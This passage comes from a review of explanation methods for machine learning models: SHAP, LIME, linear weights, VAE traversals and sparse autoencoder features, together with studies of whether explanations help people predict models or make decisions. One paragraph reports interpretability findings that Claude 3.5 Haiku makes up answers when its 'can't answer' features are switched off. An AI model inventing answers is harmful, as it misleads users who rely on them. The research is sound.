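A weak correlation could mean that the attributions are poor or that the test can't detect good ones. To tell these apart, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited 100 sentences so that they knew the cause of any change in the output. They either added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence with no sentiment word or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. GPT-2 Small's output moved in the expected direction for 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the measurement works, though not very reliably.

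They then checked whether each method ranked the features the edit had changed above randomly chosen ones. They scored this by AUC (also called AUROC), where guessing would give 0.5.

| Edit | SHAP values for the sentence | Averaged SHAP values | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentiment | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Deleted sentiment | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

This is SHAP's best result against weights. But the inserted clause always had the same form, so some of the changed features may respond to the clause rather than to its sentiment.

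For deletions, no method did noticeably better than guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation is that a feature's SHAP value depends on how far the feature is from its average. Once a word is gone, the features it activated are likely to be zero. If those features are rarely active, their averages are also near zero, so their SHAP values are tiny. A user who wants to know why a review did not come across as positive may therefore learn little from a list of SHAP values.

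Explanations of larger models can also miss inactive features that matter. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how features influence one another inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model makes up answers partly because other features have switched off its "can't answer" features. Their diagrams show only active features, so they omit the ones that were switched off. The researchers could find these missing features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

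### How much weight the result can bear

A rank correlation of 0.256 leaves most of the differences between features unexplained, and even 0.410 is too weak to predict the direction of a particular feature's effect with confidence. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features each, and no correlation stayed significant after correction. With only 20 features per draw, this is weak evidence against the result. The average correlations, 0.264 for SHAP and size and 0.320 for weights and direction, were similar to those for all 116 features.

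All of this evidence comes from one dataset and one layer of a model with 124 million parameters, released in 2019. The choice of sparse autoencoder may matter as much as the choice of language model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to a single word in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Removing such a feature usually lowered the model's score for that word. But with one family of sparse autoencoders, the word returned to near its original rank 96–98% of the time, while with others it tended not to recover, even in the same language model.

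### Explaining the probe or the language model

The most serious limitation is that the SHAP values and weights describe the linear probe, while the experiment measures effects on GPT-2 Small. The SHAP values reproduce the probe's output exactly, so they are faithful to the probe and fail only as explanations of GPT-2 Small.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in which a signal's weight does not reflect its effect on the language model. Suppose that two internal signals always have the same value and the language model uses only the second. A probe trained only on the first will give it a weight of 1, yet changing it has no effect on the language model. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, no statistic based only on naturally occurring activations and outputs can determine the effect of an intervention that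 moves the activations in a way they never vary naturally.

Their alternative is to take the slope of the language model's own output with respect to its activations and multiply it by the planned change. They tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Unlike Xie and Al-Moubayed's probes, their linear probes used one feature at a time, so a coefficient could also reflect the effects of correlated features.

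For small changes to the 380 features with the largest probe coefficients, the slope gave the right direction every time. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large, and its sign was wrong for 21% to 50% of features, depending on the model. The success of the slope is no surprise, since a slope is by definition the effect of a very small change. Removing a feature entirely is a harder test:

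| Model | Slope: right direction | Probe: right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's figures look worse than chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe used only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever a feature was active only earlier in the text. When both methods predicted a noticeable average effect for a feature, the probe and the slope agreed on its direction about two thirds of the time. That fits better with the moderate correlation that Xie and Al-Moubayed found for weights.

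Guo and colleagues did not test SHAP. But in a linear probe, a coefficient that is 100 times too large makes the SHAP value 100 times too large, so switching from weights to SHAP cannot correct a probe that misrepresents the language model.

The same distinction matters for anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features of Gemma 2 that detect a pattern in the input are rarely the ones that affect the output. Strengthening a feature that detects the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from that word. Strengthening one that promotes "hair" produced fluent sentences about hair. When they kept only features with a measurable effect on the output, their score on a steering benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. (Their headline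 improvement of two to three times is relative to scores that other researchers had reported.)

Weights can also be informative if they belong to the language model itself. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each feature's decoder pattern by the weights that turn the model's final activations into scores for words, which shows which words the feature should promote. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they paired features that pointed clearly to a group of related words with comparable features that did not. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the feature with a clear group changed the expected word's score more than removing the other feature.

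Even explanations based on the language model's own computations are accurate only within a limited range. Guo and colleagues found that their slopes remained useful when they raised a feature by its highest observed level. When they raised it by five times that level, the slopes' predictions were off by more than half the predicted effect for most features in their main selection. *DifFRACT* (2026) cites an average rank correlation of 0.72 between the influences that Ameisen and colleagues predicted and the effects of removing features. That is much higher than any correlation in the GPT-2 Small test, although the tests differ. Ameisen and colleagues report that their predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers later.

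## Which explanations help people predict what the model will do?

People can predict a linear model's output better when it has only two weights and they can see both. LIME has also helped people predict the output of a model of personal data. The evidence for SHAP values is weaker because the main study comparing them with LIME had no group without explanations. VAE-generated examples have helped people predict when a model will be uncertain, which is different from predicting its output.

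### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal used two tests of simulatability. In forward simulation, a participant sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

One counterfactual question is what the lender's applicant with both problems would score without the late payment. The correct answer is 30. A user who subtracts the late payment's SHAP value of 12.5 from the score of 60 would answer 47.5. This misuses the SHAP value, which is a share of the gap between the score and the average, but a user given only SHAP values has no other number for the late payment. Subtracting the global surrogate's weight of 20 gives 40, and subtracting LIME's weight of 23.3 gives 36.7. A latent traversal gives the right answer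 only if it happens to include an applicant with high debt and no late payment.

In forward simulation, an explanation of the test input can reveal the model's prediction. The SHAP values for an input add up to the prediction when the model's average prediction is included, so anyone who sees these numbers can calculate the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained 16 examples and tested participants on different ones. They also chose test inputs so that the model was right on half of them. Otherwise, participants could have done well by working out the true answer and assuming that the model's prediction matched it.

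### Why a control without explanations is needed

People can learn a lot about a model just from examples of its predictions. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) trained a classifier to distinguish two kinds of animal made of blocks. The animals differed mainly in the position of their arms, but their colour and rotation were also made informative. Thirty people saw a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score, with no other explanation. 83% recognised that the classifier used arm position, 43% that it used colour and 47% that it used rotation. If a study added SHAP values and found the same percentages, they would have shown no benefit, but the study could detect this only with a control group that saw the examples alone.

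In Hase and Bansal's study, participants predicted the model's output correctly 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables before they saw any explanations, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then measured how much each participant's accuracy changed after seeing explanations.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people can improve through practice in this order, because they answer the same questions twice. They instead assigned each of their 1,150 participants to a single condition, and added a group that saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, in case seeing any explanation makes people pay more attention. Compared with people who saw no explanation, this group was about 5% less accurate on two of the three tasks and 2% more accurate on the other. Practice probably had little effect on Hase and Bansal's results, since several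 of their methods produced almost no improvement.

### LIME helped with tables but not with text

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network predicted from personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data. An asterisk marks p < .05.

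| Explanation | Tables | Text | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.25* | 0.99 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchor (rules) | 5.01 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Decision Boundary | 5.27 | −1.93 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Prototype (similar known cases) | 1.68 | 3.68 | −2.64 | 9.53* |
| All four combined | 0.33 | 3.80 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

LIME's result on tables (p = .014) is the best evidence that local weights help people simulate a complex model, but it isn't strong. Even if none of the methods had any effect, we would expect one of the 20 comparisons to reach p < .05 by chance, and two did. The estimates are also imprecise, because each combination of method and data had only about four tests. On tables, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points for LIME and from about −5 to 15 for Decision Boundary (p = .271), so the study can't show which is better.

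Besides the five selected features and their weights, the LIME display showed participants the intercept, the sum of the weights and the surrogate's prediction. Someone who saw only the weights might have done worse.

One film review illustrates how LIME can fail on text. The model rated the review positive, and LIME gave five of its words weights smaller than 0.04 each, with an intercept of 0.91. The model rated an altered version with three of those five words changed as negative, although a reader would expect from LIME's numbers that changing a few words would make no difference.

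Decision Boundary is only loosely related to a VAE traversal. It makes random edits to the input until some edited versions get a different prediction, then picks the version with the fewest edits. It uses the classifier's own latent space only to break ties, by choosing the version closest to the original. It then shows the edits one by one, with the classifier's scores at each step.

For the refused loan applicant with both problems, Decision Boundary would remove only one of them, while the search along the financial distress factor removed both. Decision Boundary's edits can also be unrealistic, because it has no decoder to keep them close to the data. Its results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about VAEs.

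Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On tabular data, the combined explanations got the second-highest rating, 5.10, but improved accuracy by only 0.33 points. For individual questions about tabular data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that ratings predicted correct answers, though the intervals are wide enough that a modest relationship is possible.

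### How many weights can a person use?

The weights of a linear model describe it completely. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can use them, in experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people saw apartments in New York. Four groups got price estimates from a linear model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for the ten typical apartments in the test, so only the presentation differed.

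Participants first studied ten apartments with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new ones. Of the four groups, those who saw the two-feature model's weights made the smallest errors. Those who saw all eight weights made the largest, doing worse even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same results. The researchers had predicted that seeing two weights would help, but they looked for harm from seeing eight only after noticing signs of information overload. The harm is unlikely to be an accident, since it appeared in both experiments.

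Participants could have calculated each prediction exactly from the eight weights, but they would have had to multiply eight values by eight weights and add up the results for each apartment, and presumably few did. Selbæk and Hammer's fixed formula for rebuilding predictions doesn't have this difficulty, but a user might find a surrogate with two weights more helpful than an exact model with eight.

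*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes how people use weights to work out which change to an input would alter the prediction. Some calculate backwards from the numbers. Others replace the exact weights with a rough impression of each feature's importance. Because the reasoning is demanding, people may also reuse a recent answer. With few features, a rough impression may be close enough to the real weights, but errors can accumulate as the number of features grows.

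### Changing a prediction without being able to guess it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 people to guess whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake, and then to edit the review to make the model less confident. Participants could not change what the review said about the stay. The researchers chose this task because people are poor at spotting fake reviews, so few participants would have firm expectations about the model.

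One model was a logistic regression and the other was BERT, a language model. During 20 training reviews, some participants saw words highlighted based on the explanation method, and the highlights updated as they edited. The ten test reviews had no highlights, but participants could still see how their edits affected the prediction. For two of the BERT groups, Arora and colleagues trained a linear surrogate on BERT's predictions for about 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. The table shows the results, and its last two columns cover only the test reviews.

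| Model | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Average fall in confidence (points) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Weights of the linear surrogate | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
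| BERT | The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, not even the exact weights of the logistic regression. For editing, the clearest success is in the last row, where participants saw the surrogate's highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. They changed BERT's prediction two and a half times as often as the control group. The surrogate's highlights alone also appeared to help, but that result could be due to chance (p < .1). Arora and colleagues describe the gain from the logistic regression's own weights as significant at the 5% level, but the 95% interval in their table includes zero (−0.2 to 6.0 points).

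The difference between LIME and the global surrogate makes sense, because a word's weight in the global surrogate is the same in every review. Participants could learn a few useful words and use them in later reviews, whereas LIME's weights for one review may not apply to the next. Participants who saw LIME's explanations did use the highlights, since the first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words in 67% of cases. But editing these words reduced BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by the other methods.

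The participants who were best at changing BERT's predictions were no better than the control group at guessing them. A person can change a prediction by knowing a few words that push it in one direction, but guessing it also requires judging how all the words in the review add up. A user can therefore learn from an explanation how to influence or game a model without getting better at predicting what it will do.

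*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) also studied how people change inputs. It compared SHAP with an interactive diagram of a model's causal structure, using 18 participants without expertise in machine learning. Participants using the diagram made 47% fewer changes to features that had no effect on the outcome. Such a diagram is possible only if the model has a causal structure, so it can't replace SHAP for the lender's neural network.

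### SHAP against LIME

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. They assigned 24 people with technical backgrounds to LIME and 22 to SHAP. A neural network classified homes in Boston as low-, medium- or high-priced from five features. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because participants in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate.

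In the first part, participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes and answered questions about how the features affected the model's classification of two others. Overall, the average scores did not differ significantly (13.7 out of 16 for SHAP and 11.4 for LIME). For the home on which the model was more confident, SHAP users scored 8.2 out of 8 after a statistical adjustment and LIME users scored 5.4. For the other home, where the model was close to choosing a different class, SHAP users scored 5.5 and LIME users 6.0.

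The fall for SHAP was statistically significant, but only one home represented each situation, so another difference between the two homes might explain it. The way the software draws SHAP values may also matter, because it stretches the bars to fill the chart and can make tiny values look large. Several participants said the changing scale had misled them.

In the second part, participants saw one explained home from each price class, then predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They predicted the output for the same two homes again after seeing more explanations, including some of misclassified homes and of counterfactuals.

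| Method | Correct predictions, first attempt | Correct predictions, second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 of 48 (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| SHAP | 15 of 44 (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

On the first attempt, SHAP's users did about as well as if they had guessed at random among three classes. On the second, LIME's users scored significantly higher on average than SHAP's (p = .029). But this score also included points for answers to other questions and for naming the home's true price class. When Jalali and colleagues compared only the answers about the model's prediction, the difference between LIME's and SHAP's users was not significant (p = .20).

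Both groups improved, which suggests that people learn more from explanations of varied cases near the boundary than from explanations of typical ones. Some of the improvement may come from having a second try. Since every participant saw explanations, the study can't show whether either method helped more than seeing the same homes with no explanation.

A newer result for SHAP has the same limitation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) collected 360 predictions of whether a forecasting model's output would rise, fall or stay about the same after a change to the three features with the largest SHAP values. With SHAP values, 53.3% of the predictions were correct. Adding a written explanation raised this to 57.9%, but the difference was not significant (p = .27). The output rose in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time, compared with 33% for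 random guessing.

### Does higher fidelity help people?

SHAP reproduces a model's predictions better than LIME when a formula calculates them from the explanations, but in these studies it has no clear advantage when people use the explanations to predict what the model will do. Colin and colleagues tested whether fidelity was related to usefulness across six methods that highlight the parts of an image that affect its classification. The six included integrated gradients but not SHAP or LIME.

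Explanations helped much more on some tasks than on others. One classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the image backgrounds. In the last round, people who saw no explanations predicted its output correctly 63% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw integrated gradients and 84% for those who saw Grad-CAM. For a classifier of plant leaves, the best methods raised accuracy by about 13% relative to the control. For a classifier that often confused two species of fox, no method helped.

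Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. The methods with the best fidelity were often among the least useful. Six methods per task are too few to conclude that fidelity makes explanations less useful, but the results show that a fidelity ranking can't replace a test with people.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed to help users with the fox images because they show which parts of an image affect the classifier's output, but not which features of those parts matter. If the heatmap highlights the ears of both species, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to their shape or their colour. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used handwritten 3s and 8s to make a similar argument for traversals. A traversal could show the ears changing shape, which might help users, but Colin and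 colleagues did not test one.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) isolates the effect of fidelity more directly. Participants learn to predict how a system classifies time series, using heatmaps that overlap with the truly relevant region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The heatmaps all have the same format, unlike explanations from competing methods. This design can show how much fidelity people need, but not whether SHAP or LIME is easier to use.

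### Can people work with latent factors?

A traversal can help people predict a model only if they understand what its latent factors do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested this understanding without using a predictive model. Participants saw a target and a generated example, and moved one slider per factor until the two matched closely enough. They could skip a target after 30 to 45 seconds. Each group had 15 people, and each model had five factors. The table shows the share of targets they matched.

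| Source of the factors | Simple shapes | Curves | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 15% | 34% | 38% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% | 40% |
| VAE trained to keep its factors independent | – | – | 62% |
| The same, also trained with digit labels | – | – | 73% |
| The true factors behind the data | 75% | 83% | – |

The standard VAE was much easier to use than an ordinary autoencoder on the artificial data, but hardly easier on the digits. The largest gain on the digits came from training the VAE to keep its factors independent. Adding labels gained another 11 points, probably because one control then selected the digit and the others changed its style. The digit results exclude people who matched none of the seven targets, so they probably overstate how well a typical user would do.

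A static latent traversal was less informative. In this version of the task, participants saw rows of examples in which one factor changed, and judged whether that factor was low, medium or high in a new example. Their results did not clearly distinguish the true factors from an autoencoder's tangled ones. People who thought aloud during the task said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the factor meant. Participants also struggled to notice when a shape moved from left to right, the same direction as the row, but were almost perfect when it moved up and down.

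Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, provide the closest thing to a simulation test of a VAE explanation. Their neural networks give a prediction and an estimate of how uncertain it is. When the uncertainty is high, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) searches a VAE's latent factors for a similar case about which the network would be confident. The search minimises

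uncertainty + distance from the original input

The user sees the original case next to the decoded one, with the differences highlighted. In the user study, participants saw such a pair and predicted whether the network would be certain or uncertain about a third case. The questions came from data on law students and on criminal defendants. Ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions for each of four ways of choosing the confident case:

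| Source of the confident case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Picked by other people as similar | 62.2% |
| Picked at random | 61.7% |
| One step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

The random cases are a control, because they are ordinary examples not chosen to explain anything. CLUE's lead over them is the largest gain from an explanation in any of these studies that use tabular data. The statistical tests assumed that answers from the same person were independent, which Antorán and colleagues acknowledge may not hold, but a gap of 20 points is hard to dismiss.

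Although the last method in the table uses a linear approximation, the people in the study never saw any weights, so the result doesn't compare VAEs with linear weights as explanations. Participants saw a case produced by a single large step, and that case may have been quite unrealistic. The study also did not test a search comparable to Decision Boundary's that looked for the fewest changes to the original features, so Decision Boundary's advantage may come from its careful search and not from the VAE.

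CLUE's result also doesn't carry over directly to the lender's scores. Knowing that a network's predictions are uncertain for young applicants with unusual records doesn't tell a user whether it will approve them. In one of the sample questions, the confident case differed from the uncertain one in race, previous reoffending and number of convictions. A participant could learn that these changes together made the prediction confident, but not which of them mattered.

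### Simulation without people

Some recent studies replace the human participant with another model, which is cheaper and allows far more trials. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a second model the features that an explanation ranks highest and trains it to reproduce the predictions of the model being explained. Both models have the same architecture. If the explanation makes the predictions easier to reproduce, the study treats that as an approximate measure of its usefulness to people.

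Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants did worse when they could see a model's eight weights than when they couldn't. A trained network can easily use eight weights, so there is reason for caution about using networks in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models used as simulators can bypass the explanations. For example, a simulator may be able to predict how a film review will be classified from the review alone, so its accuracy with an explanation has to be compared with its accuracy without one, as with people.

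Two other papers from 2026 apply simulation tests to language models' explanations of their own behavior. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* uses both people and language models as judges, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares a model's own written reasons with feature attributions put into words. Neither paper compares SHAP values, linear weights and VAEs with one another, so they don't change the earlier results.

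## Do the explanations improve decisions, and which do people prefer?

In a study with 3,735 case reviews, SHAP values made people more confident in their decisions but did not reliably make the decisions better. A chart based on the weights of a cancer model did not make doctors more willing to use the model's advice. No study appears to have tested whether latent traversals from a VAE improve decisions. Researchers have more often asked people which explanations they like than tested whether explanations improve decisions.

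### What counts as a better decision?

A loan officer usually has to decide whether to believe the model's score, not predict it, because the score is on the screen. An explanation helps if it leads the officer to accept more of the model's correct predictions, reject more of its wrong ones, or both. Accepting wrong predictions too readily is called over-reliance or automation bias.

An explanation can raise the accuracy of people's decisions even when it makes them over-rely on the model. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and the officer agrees with it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The officer then makes 68 correct decisions, by accepting 64 correct predictions and rejecting 4 wrong ones. If an explanation makes the model look more convincing, so that the officer agrees with it 95% of the time, the officer makes 77 correct decisions but catches only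 one of the model's 20 mistakes instead of four. If the model had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have left the officer's accuracy at 50%.

To show whether explanations improve decisions, a study has to count how often people follow correct predictions separately from how often they follow wrong ones. It also has to measure confidence separately for right and wrong decisions, because confidence is useful when the decision is right and harmful when it is wrong. Asking people which explanation they prefer does not measure whether they follow the right predictions or are confident in the right decisions.

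### SHAP values raised confidence but not accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 people review cases from five datasets: two on credit and one each on income, pregnancy risks and card fraud. For each case, the screen showed the data and a model's risk score. Except in a control condition, it also showed a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The conditions with explanations differed only in the version of SHAP used.

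The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The first two columns compare each version against showing no explanation, and the last compares it against the average explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values drawn evenly from a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
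| Marginal, drawn together | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values from cases altered to change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Values from cases with chosen model scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

If people were strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. If they found the average explanation clear half the time, they would find the version that uses zeros clear 36% of the time and the version that draws each feature separately 60% of the time.

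No version had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the explanations were useless. For conditional SHAP, the standard error gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 1.44 for the odds ratio. For someone who was right 75% of the time without an explanation, that corresponds to being right 67% to 81% of the time with one.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP values create a risk of automation bias, since confidence rose without a gain in accuracy. The warning is reasonable, but they did not report how often participants followed wrong predictions with and without explanations. Participants were far less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth (odds ratio 0.19), so they tended to err when the model did. But that figure combines all the conditions, so it can't show that the explanations made the problem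 worse.

The values on the screen were also approximations, because the researchers trained neural networks to imitate KernelSHAP and produce values quickly. For most versions, the network's top feature matched KernelSHAP's at least 80% of the time, but it matched only 63% of the time for conditional SHAP and 53% for the version based on altered cases. These two versions raised confidence most. This may be a coincidence, but it means participants did not notice, or did not mind, that the chart often had the wrong feature at the top. The mismatches also weaken the claim that the comparison isolates the definitions of SHAP from errors in computing them.

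The researchers say that the choice of version made no meaningful difference to review time either, but their estimates suggest one exception. A typical review took 16% longer with the version that uses zeros than with no explanation, and this difference is more than three times its standard error. People also rated that version the least clear.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. They handled typical cases about 12% faster than the others but were no more accurate. About two thirds of the participants had used Shapley-based explanations before, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, the fraud-detection firm that supplied the card-payment data, although finding no benefit from explanations doesn't obviously serve the firm's interests.

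### Fidelity scores did not predict what helped

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether standard automatic measures predict people's responses. One measure is how quickly the model becomes uncertain as features are removed in order of importance. The version that uses zeros did best by this measure, but people found it the most confusing. The version based on cases with chosen model scores concentrated its attributions on the fewest features, and people found it the second most confusing.

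After the researchers controlled for case difficulty and participant experience, none of the measures had a positive association with clarity or confidence. Concentrating the attributions on fewer features was associated with lower confidence. This is only weak evidence about whether people prefer short explanations, because every version's chart had four bars. In the card-payment data, which had 54 features, participants couldn't see whether the other 50 had small or large attributions.

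A good explanation can also lower users' confidence. If it shows that a model's score depends on something irrelevant, users should be less confident in that score. A fidelity metric that fails to predict confidence may still measure fidelity well, but a firm can't use it to choose the version its analysts will find clearest.

The study did not compare SHAP with the other two kinds of explanation. One of the two models for each dataset was a logistic regression, but participants saw its SHAP values, not its weights, and no condition used a VAE.

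### Doctors and the weights of a cancer model

The best evidence on weights comes from general practitioners in Britain who used QCancer, a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and other risk factors. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) summarises two earlier experiments. In the first, doctors saw QCancer's estimate for a patient without an explanation. Seeing it changed how inclined they were to refer the patient 26% of the time, but reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The decisions that changed became more consistent with clinical guidelines.

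In the second experiment, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of the relative weights of the patient's risk factors, based on the model's regression coefficients. The chart did not increase doctors' trust in the model or their use of its advice. Pálfi and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have found the chart hard to understand.

Doctors probably relied too little on QCancer, since its advice moved their decisions towards the guidelines. An explanation that made them more confident in the model might have helped these patients, but the same increase in confidence could harm a bank that uses a poor fraud model. The chart's failure also doesn't show that weights can't help, because doctors can't work out the risk from relative weights. A study of a simple points system could test whether weights help when doctors can add them up to get the score.

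Rago and colleagues then studied whether a simpler explanation would be easier to understand. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which resets one feature to a reference value and reports how much the prediction changes. Unlike SHAP values, these changes need not add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the reference prediction.

One of the invented patients was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with difficulty swallowing, indigestion and loss of appetite. QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to the difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to her age and 22.1 to the indigestion. The six numbers in the explanation add up to 108 points, more than three times the predicted risk. Each number correctly shows how much the prediction would change if only that feature changed, which is often what a patient wants to know.

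The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP values as charts and Occlusion-1 as either charts or short sentences. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for Occlusion-1 than for SHAP, and an asterisk marks p < .05.

| Occlusion-1 shown as | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
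|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.57* |
| Sentences | 0.80* | 0.67* | 0.46* | 0.23 |

The public felt they understood the sentences better, but not the charts, so the format probably mattered more to them than the method. The students' ratings are harder to interpret. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP values as sentences because they thought no short sentence could represent a SHAP value fairly. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would still prefer Occlusion-1 if both methods were presented in sentences.

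Average ratings of understanding were between 5.5 and 6.8, but when participants had to pick the correct definition of the percentages from four options, only the medical students did reliably better than guessing, and only for Occlusion-1. The estimated odds imply that about 39% of them chose correctly in that case. One of the wrong options was "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", which is close to what a SHAP value is, so the test may have been too strict for people who had roughly understood SHAP.

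Most participants could still name the most important feature in an explanation, even without knowing what the numbers measured. That may be enough for a patient who wants to know the main reason for a high risk, but not for one who wants to know how much giving up smoking would help.

Neither group made a medical decision and nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the results can't show whether the explanations would improve referrals. Rago and colleagues cite a study of intensive care doctors in which attributions had no benefit over a prediction alone when the doctors chose prescriptions. In that study, how well doctors said they understood the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

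### Do people prefer pictures or words?

Format also matters in the comparison between generated images and heatmaps. Luss and colleagues ran two surveys in which information technology workers saw photos of faces that a classifier had labelled by age, sex and whether the person was smiling. The workers rated how useful each explanation was for understanding what the classifier had based its labels on.

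The researchers' own method gives two explanations. One is a small set of image patches that is enough for the classifier to give the same answer. The other is a similar face that the classifier labels differently, along with the names of the features added, such as makeup or high cheekbones. Together, they had a slight advantage over LIME and Grad-CAM. In the second survey, people rated the two parts separately, and the advantage came mainly from the altered face. They rated the patches about as highly as Grad-CAM.

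Luss and colleagues think the altered faces did well because users could read what had changed, whereas they had to work out the meaning of a heatmap for themselves. This is plausible, but then the survey can't separate the benefit of a generated example from that of a caption. A LIME explanation with the caption "the classifier looked at the mouth" might have done as well.

The survey's design may also have lowered LIME's ratings. In a separate comparison on faces, LIME selected 75 patches on average and the researchers' method selected 16. Luss and colleagues limited LIME to the smaller number in the survey to make the comparison fair, but they also report that people found explanations with few patches less useful.

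This is only indirect evidence about VAEs, because the named changes came from classifiers trained on labelled photos, so users never had to interpret an unlabelled latent factor. For the skin lesions, the researchers had to name the VAE's factors, and users might find such names less convincing or accept them too easily.

The survey also didn't involve a decision. Testing decisions requires people trained to judge the cases. In one study, two radiologists assessed chest X-ray predictions with both an autoencoder's counterfactuals and traditional attributions, but two readers are too few to show how radiologists in general would respond.

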